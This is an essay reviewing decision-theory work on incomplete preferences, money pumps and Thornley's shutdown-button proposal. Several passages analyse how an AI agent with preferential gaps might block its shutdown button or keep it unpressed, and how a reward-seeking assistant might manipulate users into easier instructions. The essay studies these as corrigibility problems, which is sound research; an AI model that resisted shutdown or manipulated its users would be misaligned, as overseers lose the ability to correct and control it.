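This is a disagreement about behavior, and Petersen's theorems don't settle it. He replied that choices are poor evidence of preferences. An agent that takes A over B may be indifferent between them or unable to compare them, and when chance is involved, its choice also depends on its beliefs. He thought his results were a reason for optimism, but he couldn't give a definite answer because he had not yet formally described an agent that follows both DSM and Thornley's other conditions.

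Petersen argued that what is permitted matters because an agent with several permissible trajectories doesn't mind which of them it gets or with what probability, so it has no reason to interfere with the odds.

That isn't true in general. Suppose the agent that can't say how many eggs an album is worth can have ten eggs, ten albums or four of each. All three options are permissible, since none has at least as much of both goods as another. But a coin flip between ten eggs and ten albums gives an average of five of each, and the agent prefers that to a sure four of each. So it would give up something to move probability from four of each to the other two options, even though all three are permissible.

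This resembles the bargains Wentworth and Lorell expected between subagents. Wentworth feared that an agent would make such bargains about the button, getting it pressed when that gives good results and keeping it unpressed when that gives better ones. Petersen asked for a commitment that the agent itself, not its imagined subagents, would strictly prefer to what it already does under DSM. Nobody in the thread produced one. Wentworth later suggested working through a case in which the trades come up by chance and the agent can commit in advance, possibly at random.

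### Reaching A+ through B

A second commenter thought Petersen's request missed the point, and suggested that the reason nobody can improve on what the DSM agent does may be that it already makes the bargains subagents would make.

The commenter's example was the sweetening tree, where an agent that holds A can get A+ only by first swapping A for B. If it refuses the swap, it misses a sure gain. If it accepts, it trades across the preferential gap between A and B to get something better than A. Petersen answered that DSM allows the agent to end up with either A+ or B and doesn't require either one. The commenter replied that the agent still has to make the first swap.

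The commenter is right. The agent never keeps A, so the prospect of A+ makes it reliably choose B over A, even though it can't rank the two. Petersen's answer addresses where the agent may end up, but the objection concerns what it does before it gets there. If the button is unpressed in A and A+ and pressed in B, the agent will take steps that affect the button. The commenter added that if such an agent breaks ties in favor of the kind of outcome it started with, it will steer toward the best outcome it can foresee in which the button is unpressed, and will keep it from being pressed if necessary.

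Thornley answers that an agent can be trained to have strict preferences that rule this out. He proposes a principle called timestep dominance, which requires the agent to strictly prefer one gamble to another if the first gives at least as much expected utility for every possible time of shutdown, and more for at least one.

For example, suppose an agent can leave the button alone or spend some effort on blocking it:

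| | Utility if shutdown is early | Utility if shutdown is late | Chance of late shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button | 1 | 3 | 10% |
| Block the button | 0 | 2 | 90% |

An ordinary expected-utility maximizer blocks the button, because that gives an average of 1.8 instead of 1.2. Thornley's agent leaves the button alone, because it does better that way whether shutdown comes early or late. Thornley argued that trammelling can turn a gap into a preference but can't reverse an existing strict preference, so it shouldn't lead the agent to block the button. He called this new thinking and wasn't yet confident in it.

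The argument works only if resisting has some downside for the agent. Another commenter pointed out that it might not, since an agent may have idle computing time, or may need fewer resources to make up data for its operators than to gather it. If resisting has no downside, leaving the button alone no longer timestep-dominates, and the principle doesn't determine what the agent does. How often that would happen depends on the agent's circumstances, which none of the theorems cover.

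### Explaining choices in hindsight

A third objection is that any finished series of choices could have come from an agent with complete preferences. In the comments under *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen himself said that a choice can always be explained in different ways afterward, and that the hard part is predicting it. A commenter agreed that incomplete preferences are useful for prediction, but asked why we shouldn't just build an agent with complete preferences if those could have produced the same behavior.

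Petersen had illustrated his point about prediction with an agent that chooses twice and keeps both things. It first picks from A and B+, then from A+ and B. A+ is better than A and B+ is better than B, but the agent can't rank any A-type option against any B-type option. There are four possible results:

- A and A+
- A and B
- B+ and A+
- B+ and B

If only the contents of the final pair matter, the agent rules out the pair A and B, because the pair B+ and A+ improves on both items. The other three pairs are permissible. This depends on letting the agent match A with A+ and B with B+, although it gets them in a different order. If the order mattered, the agent would have to compare A with B+ and B with A+, which it can't do, so all four pairs would be permissible.

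Now suppose we model the agent as indifferent between A and B+. Since B+ is better than B, A must be better than B too, and A+ better still. The model predicts that the agent will never take B+ and then B, but the agent might do so. Every complete ranking of the four items makes this kind of mistake. To leave all three pairs open, A would have to be exactly as good as B+, and A+ as good as B. But since B+ is better than B, that would make A better than A+, which contradicts A+ being better than A.

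A ranking of whole pairs does avoid it, because it can treat the three permissible pairs as equally good and put the fourth below them. For any single tree, we can likewise give every permissible plan a utility of 1 and every other plan 0, so the commenter is right that some complete agent fits any one problem. But we would have to construct a new agent for each problem, so this doesn't help with predictions. Such an agent also wouldn't suit Thornley's purposes, because an agent that is indifferent between two options will choose either one if it is slightly improved.

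Charlie Steiner had made a similar objection to Thornley in a comment on Thornley's post (as EJT) about coherence theorems. Steiner said that an agent following Thornley's policy has incomplete preferences and a memory. He argued that if the agent runs for long enough, it will already have encountered whatever people might offer it, and its preferences will look complete from the outside.

Thornley called these great points and said he was still working out his view. He later conceded to another commenter that the agent must act as if its preferences were complete after a wide enough variety of decisions, but added that this might take a very long time or never happen. For example, an agent that has chosen A over B can no longer choose B− over A, but it can still choose either of A and B+, or either of B and A−.

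This is compatible with Petersen's claim that some choices always stay open. In the example with three classes, a1, b1 and c1 stay open forever, but an agent with complete preferences would treat them the same way if it were indifferent among the three and liked everything else less. Open choices among the best options therefore don't show that an agent's preferences are incomplete. To see that, an observer has to look at the lesser options. When none of the best three is available, Petersen's extended rule lets the agent choose either option between a2 and b2, and also between a2 and b3, although it always takes b2 over b3. No complete ranking allows that, since a2 can't be exactly as good as both b2 and b3.

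## Does the result show that completeness is not required of rational agents or capable AI?

People use money pumps to argue both that rationality requires complete preferences and that advanced AI systems will have them. Either claim could be true without the other. For example, engineers might build only AI systems with complete preferences even if rationality doesn't require them. Thornley, writing as EJT, distinguished the two claims and argued only about AI.

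Petersen's theorems give sufficient conditions for avoiding dominated strategies, so preferential gaps alone don't make an agent liable to pursue such strategies. But there could be other reasons to think that gaps are irrational, or to expect AI systems not to have them.

### Gustafsson's forcing money pump

The most careful argument that gaps are irrational is in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments*. Chang's pump only permits a loss, so Gustafsson designed one that compels it. Suppose again that an agent owns the egg (A) and can't rank it against the album (B), and that taking a dollar or two off either one doesn't help. (Gustafsson assumes that if a gap survives a small worsening on one side, it survives one on the other side too.) The agent knows that it will get up to four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the series:

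| Offer | If it accepts | If it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A− (egg minus $1) | goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | A−− (egg minus $2) | goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | B (album) | goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | B− (album minus $1) | keeps A |

Gustafsson's agent is cautious. It won't go on to a later choice that might leave it with something worse than it can have now, unless that choice might also leave it with something better. It works backward from the last offer:

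1. At offer 4 it can't rank B− against A, so it might end up with either.
2. At offer 3 it can have B. Going on might get it B−, which is worse, and can't get it anything it prefers to B. So it would accept.
3. At offer 2 the choice is therefore between A−− and B. It can't rank these, so it might end up with either.
4. At offer 1 it can have A−. Going on might get it A−−, which is worse, or B, which is no better. So it accepts.

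The agent has paid a dollar for an egg it already owned.

Everything depends on the caution, which Gustafsson derives from Chang's simpler pump. He takes it to be irrational to make both swaps there, and uses three principles to find the mistake:

- **Rational Decomposition:** if a series of choices is irrational, and the agent's beliefs and preferences are not, then at least one of the choices is irrational.
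- **Decision-Tree Separability:** whether a choice is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach from that point.
- **Future-Choice Independence:** whether a choice is rational doesn't depend on what the agent actually goes on to do.

Rational Decomposition implies that if the agent's preferences are rational, one of the two swaps must be irrational. Separability rules out the second swap, because only the album and the egg minus a dollar are left by then, and the agent has no preference between them. The first swap must therefore be irrational, and Future-Choice Independence implies that it is irrational even if the agent would have stopped at the album.

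That last step is hard to accept. Suppose the agent is certain it will stop at the album, because it always breaks such ties the same way. It is still not permitted to make the first swap, even though the swap will do it no harm. Gustafsson admits that this may seem puzzling, but replies that the derivation assumes nothing about the agent's beliefs, so certainty makes no difference. He thinks people are puzzled because they suspect that breaking the usual tie-breaking rule would be irrational. If they were right, the argument would fail, but their view contradicts Separability.

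### Should past options affect a present choice?

Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM) also contradicts Separability. At the start of Gustafsson's pump, A and B are the only acceptable results, since A is better than A− and A−−, and B is better than B−. The agent refuses the first two offers and may take the album at the third. If it refuses that too, it faces a choice between A and B−, which it can't rank. An agent that faced only this choice could take either. But DSM's look-back clause rules out B−, because A was acceptable at the start and B− was not. B− was unacceptable because B was available then, but the agent can no longer reach B.

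So Petersen and Gustafsson don't contradict each other. Gustafsson's result about agents with incomplete preferences assumes Separability, while Petersen shows how well these agents can do without it.

Gustafsson had already considered a rule much like the look-back clause, which he calls the Conservative Approach. Under this rule, an agent sticks to the plan it has adopted as long as it doesn't prefer to deviate. His objections to other kinds of resoluteness don't apply, because the agent never acts against its preferences and doesn't have to revise them. He grants that if rationality required the Conservative Approach, his argument for completeness would fail.

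But Gustafsson doesn't see why rationality would require it. Suppose the agent planned to keep A and now has to choose between A and B−. It decided against B− at the start only because B was available, and B no longer is. The loss of B is a sunk cost, and he thinks a rational agent ignores sunk costs.

The best reply I know of is in *Pick the sugar* by Seamus Bradley, who is not the Richard Bradley whose choice rule Petersen uses. It begins with a puzzle from Brian Hedden. You have no preference between a scuba holiday and a safari, and adding $50 to either wouldn't make you prefer it. On Monday you put $50 in either the box with the scuba tickets or the box with the safari tickets. On Tuesday you take one box, and you have no preference between them. But if you put the money with the safari tickets and then take the scuba tickets, you miss out on $50 you could have had by putting it in the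 other box.

Seamus Bradley's solution is that an option can be impermissible even if you prefer nothing else to it. When your preferences don't rank the options, you still have to pick one, and some ways of picking are more rational than others. Letting your earlier choice decide is a good policy because it stops you wasting money and never makes you give up something you prefer. On this view, Separability is true of choices that your preferences settle, but not of picking among options they don't rank.

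I think this answers the charge about sunk costs. Honoring a sunk cost is a mistake because it leads people to reject something they now prefer. The agent choosing between A and B− prefers neither, so it doesn't make that mistake. If it may choose by flipping a coin, it may also choose based on what it gave up earlier.

It is less clear that the agent must decide that way. DSM requires it to, and Gustafsson's derivation is blocked only if this requirement holds. Seamus Bradley leaves open whether the favored option is obligatory or merely recommended. Someone who finds Separability obvious can still conclude that preferential gaps are irrational, but they then have to accept that it is irrational to make a swap you know to be harmless.

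### How plausible is completeness in itself?

Few people find completeness obvious. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, quotes Aumann's 1962 remark that it is "perhaps the most questionable" axiom of utility theory. Aumann asked whether rationality requires a definite comparison between any two lotteries.

Gustafsson retells an example of Aumann's in which you choose between cocoa and a gamble that gives you either coffee or tea. You prefer the cocoa if the gamble will probably give you coffee, but the gamble if it will probably give you tea. Completeness and the usual axioms imply an exact probability at which your preference switches. You may find only a range of probabilities in which you can't say which you prefer.

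Gustafsson answers a related worry, that nobody could hold an opinion about every pair of options. He compares a rational agent to a calculator, which can work out the sum of any two numbers without storing every sum. Likewise, an agent has complete preferences if it would rank any two options if it compared them. This shows that a finite mind could have complete preferences, but it doesn't answer Aumann, who asked why the comparison should always produce a ranking.

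### Two difficulties that don't involve money pumps

Even if gaps never cost an agent anything in a series of trades, they cause trouble when it chooses between gambles.

Lederman describes a consumer who likes both apples and oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. The consumer can't rank keeping what they have against trading two oranges for four apples, or against trading two apples for four oranges. Someone then offers a coin flip between these two trades. On average it yields one extra apple and one extra orange, which the consumer would like. But whichever way the coin lands, they will end up with something they don't prefer to what they had.

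Lederman thinks they shouldn't prefer the coin flip. This follows from Negative Dominance, the principle that you should prefer one gamble to another only if you prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Every plausible theory of complete preferences satisfies it. The fruit example assumes that a gamble is worth its average, but Lederman shows that under natural conditions Negative Dominance also conflicts with Independence, the axiom that mixing the same chance of a third thing into two options doesn't change which one you prefer. So an agent with gaps may have to give up one of these principles, while an agent without gaps can keep both. Lederman gives up Independence and proves that the resulting theory is consistent.

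Petersen's agent instead takes the coin flip, which has a higher average on each of the agent's utility functions, and so violates Negative Dominance. An agent built on Lederman's theory wouldn't value gambles this way, and Petersen's theorems about chance wouldn't cover it.

I don't think violating Negative Dominance is a serious fault. Francis and Gustafsson (2025) give a good counterexample in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*. A job comes with $160,000 a year and 35 days of vacation, but you can instead take a mystery package, which is equally likely to be $100,000 with 55 days or $200,000 with 5 days. The mystery package averages $150,000 and 30 days, which is less money and less vacation than the fixed offer. It seems reasonable to prefer the fixed offer, even if you couldn't rank it against either of the possible packages by itself.

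Their main subject is a puzzle that the philosopher Caspar Hare raised in 2010, known as opaque sweetening. Suppose you can't rank being a lawyer against being a poet, and an extra dollar of salary wouldn't help. A fair coin will decide your career, and you can choose between two gambles:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | lawyer | poet |
| Sweetened | poet + $1 | lawyer + $1 |

The sweetened gamble gives you the same chance of each career, with a dollar added, so it looks better. But if the coin lands heads, you will get poet + $1 instead of lawyer, and if it lands tails, you will get lawyer + $1 instead of poet. You know in advance that you won't prefer the sweetened result in either case, so it's unclear why you must prefer the sweetened gamble.

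Francis and Gustafsson think you must. The two gambles offer equal prospects of fulfillment, and the sweetened one offers more money. They also have a proof, which turns on whether you should care which career goes with heads. Add an outcome that is worse than both careers in every respect, such as unemployment, and consider four gambles over three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
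|---|---|---|---|
| G1 | lawyer | poet | unemployed |
| G2 | unemployed | poet | lawyer |
| G3 | poet | unemployed | lawyer |
| G4 | poet | lawyer | unemployed |

Each gamble differs from the one before only by swapping unemployment with a career. You can easily compare unemployment with either career, so you have no reason to care which state each falls in, and you should be indifferent between each gamble and the next. By transitivity, you should be indifferent between G1 and G4. Both have the same result in state 3, so you can ignore that state, and you must also be indifferent between lawyer-then-poet and poet-then-lawyer in the other two states.

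So in the original puzzle, you can swap the careers in the plain gamble without making it better or worse. The sweetened gamble is then better by a dollar whether the coin lands heads or tails.

Petersen's agent gets this case right, since adding a dollar to both careers raises average utility on every utility function. But the proof assumes that we may ignore states in which two gambles have the same result, which is close to the Independence axiom that Lederman rejects. Someone who thinks gaps are acceptable therefore has a workable theory of gambles, but it gives up some principles people find attractive. Francis and Gustafsson are unsure that gaps are rationally permissible, and they acknowledge that money pumps against gaps need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

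### Will capable AI systems have complete preferences?

Much of this matters less for AI. Gustafsson holds that if certain preferences would force an agent into irrationality in even one possible situation, they are irrational everywhere, however unlikely that situation is. But anyone predicting what AI systems will be like has to ask how likely the situation is. Training will remove preferential gaps only if they make a system perform worse in situations it actually encounters, or if something else about training removes them.

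A system can also avoid exploitation by considering its past choices even if rationality doesn't require it to. Gustafsson notes that sticking to a plan conflicts with Separability only if we claim that rationality requires it. A system that stuck to its plan out of habit would finish his money pump with the egg or the album, without having paid a dollar.

One objection in forum discussions is that if you can build an agent that follows DSM with gaps in its preferences, you can just as easily build a similarly powerful one with complete preferences. For example, the agent that can't say how many eggs an album is worth could instead value an album at one egg. It would then need a single utility function instead of a set, and no look-back clause. This would make it simpler, and simpler designs may be easier to find through training.

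This is a reasonable point about design, but the two agents won't behave alike. The new one will pay to exchange an album for two eggs, which the old one may not do. The whole purpose of the design in Thornley's shutdown proposal is to produce that difference. Also, the fact that a simpler agent exists doesn't show that training will produce it.

Thornley thinks people who expect completeness have to argue for it. Completeness is a demanding condition. With three options, 13 of the 29 transitive patterns of preference are complete. With six options, only 4,683 of 209,527 are, or about 2 percent. These figures aren't probabilities, because training doesn't produce these patterns at random, but they do show that we shouldn't expect completeness without some pressure toward it.

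A second objection is that an intelligent agent would reflect on its preferences and close the gaps. Reflection probably would close some of them. One cause of incomplete preferences that Seamus Bradley lists is that agents don't know their own minds very well. Another is that some goods are good in different ways, and it isn't obvious what more thinking would add in those cases. On Gustafsson's account of preference, an agent has a gap between two options if it would compare them and find neither at least as good as the other. Not having compared them yet isn't enough. An agent might decide to close such a gap to avoid exploitation, but it doesn't need to if it follows DSM.

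One drawback of DSM is that it relies on memory. An agent following it has to know which plans were acceptable at the start. If someone restarts it halfway through without that record, it may take the egg minus a dollar after all. An agent with complete preferences can forget what it turned down and still choose well. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, a forum post, is right that memory protects agents with gaps from money pumps, but it goes too far in objecting that Separability amounts to assuming that agents have no memory. An agent can remember the past and use it to predict the future without violating Separability.

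Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, cite a result by Camara that for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that satisfy the rationality axioms, so agents have to approximate. They conclude that maximizing expected utility isn't always a sensible use of limited resources, even if coherence arguments succeed. This weakens the prediction that capable systems will be exact maximizers, but it doesn't favor DSM in particular, because DSM also takes a lot of computation.

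### What others have done with the result

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Thornley and Petersen as showing that rational agents needn't maximize expected utility. Thornley took no position on what rationality requires, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest in a footnote that the two arguments give strong reason to doubt Separability. I think they overstate what Petersen adds. Gustafsson knew in 2022 that a rule about sticking to plans would block his argument, but rejected the rule. Petersen shows that such a rule works in far more cases than anyone had proved, which makes it more attractive, but he doesn't address Gustafsson's objection that options that are no longer available shouldn't matter.

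Zhi-Xuan and colleagues use gaps more originally in designing AI assistants. Suppose an assistant is rewarded for how well it carries out its current instructions, and cares about its total reward over time. It then has a reason to manipulate its user into giving it easier instructions. They propose an assistant with complete preferences among the outcomes of any one sequence of instructions, and gaps between the outcomes of different sequences. It would still work hard at whatever it was told to do, but would have no consistent tendency to seek one set of instructions over another. This extends Thornley's idea about the time of shutdown to instructions in general. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say it remains unclear how to build such gaps into systems at scale.

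They also point out that completeness is weaker evidence of danger than people often assume, since even an agent that does nothing maximizes some utility function. In recent forum debate, some have likewise argued that we should stop asking whether AI systems will be expected-utility maximizers and ask instead which kinds of agent are easiest to train, which ones companies will want to deploy, and which will keep their restraints once AI systems do the research. A chess program that considers only legal moves can be superhuman at chess without trying to acquire more computers.

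In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) discuss incomplete human preferences. Developers commonly train language models by showing people two answers and asking which is better, and people can't reply that they are unable to compare them. Benavoli and colleagues prove that if someone is forced to choose between answers they can't compare, the system learning from them will treat them as less than fully rational, because they may pick one answer today and the other tomorrow. In their model, a system has less reason to defer to a user it treats as irrational, so Benavoli and colleagues want systems that can represent an inability to compare.

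This kind of training may be a better reason than any money pump to expect complete preferences in AI, because it turns people's choices into a single score and trains the model to raise it. But if completeness comes from this training, it results from how developers collect their data, and they could collect it differently.
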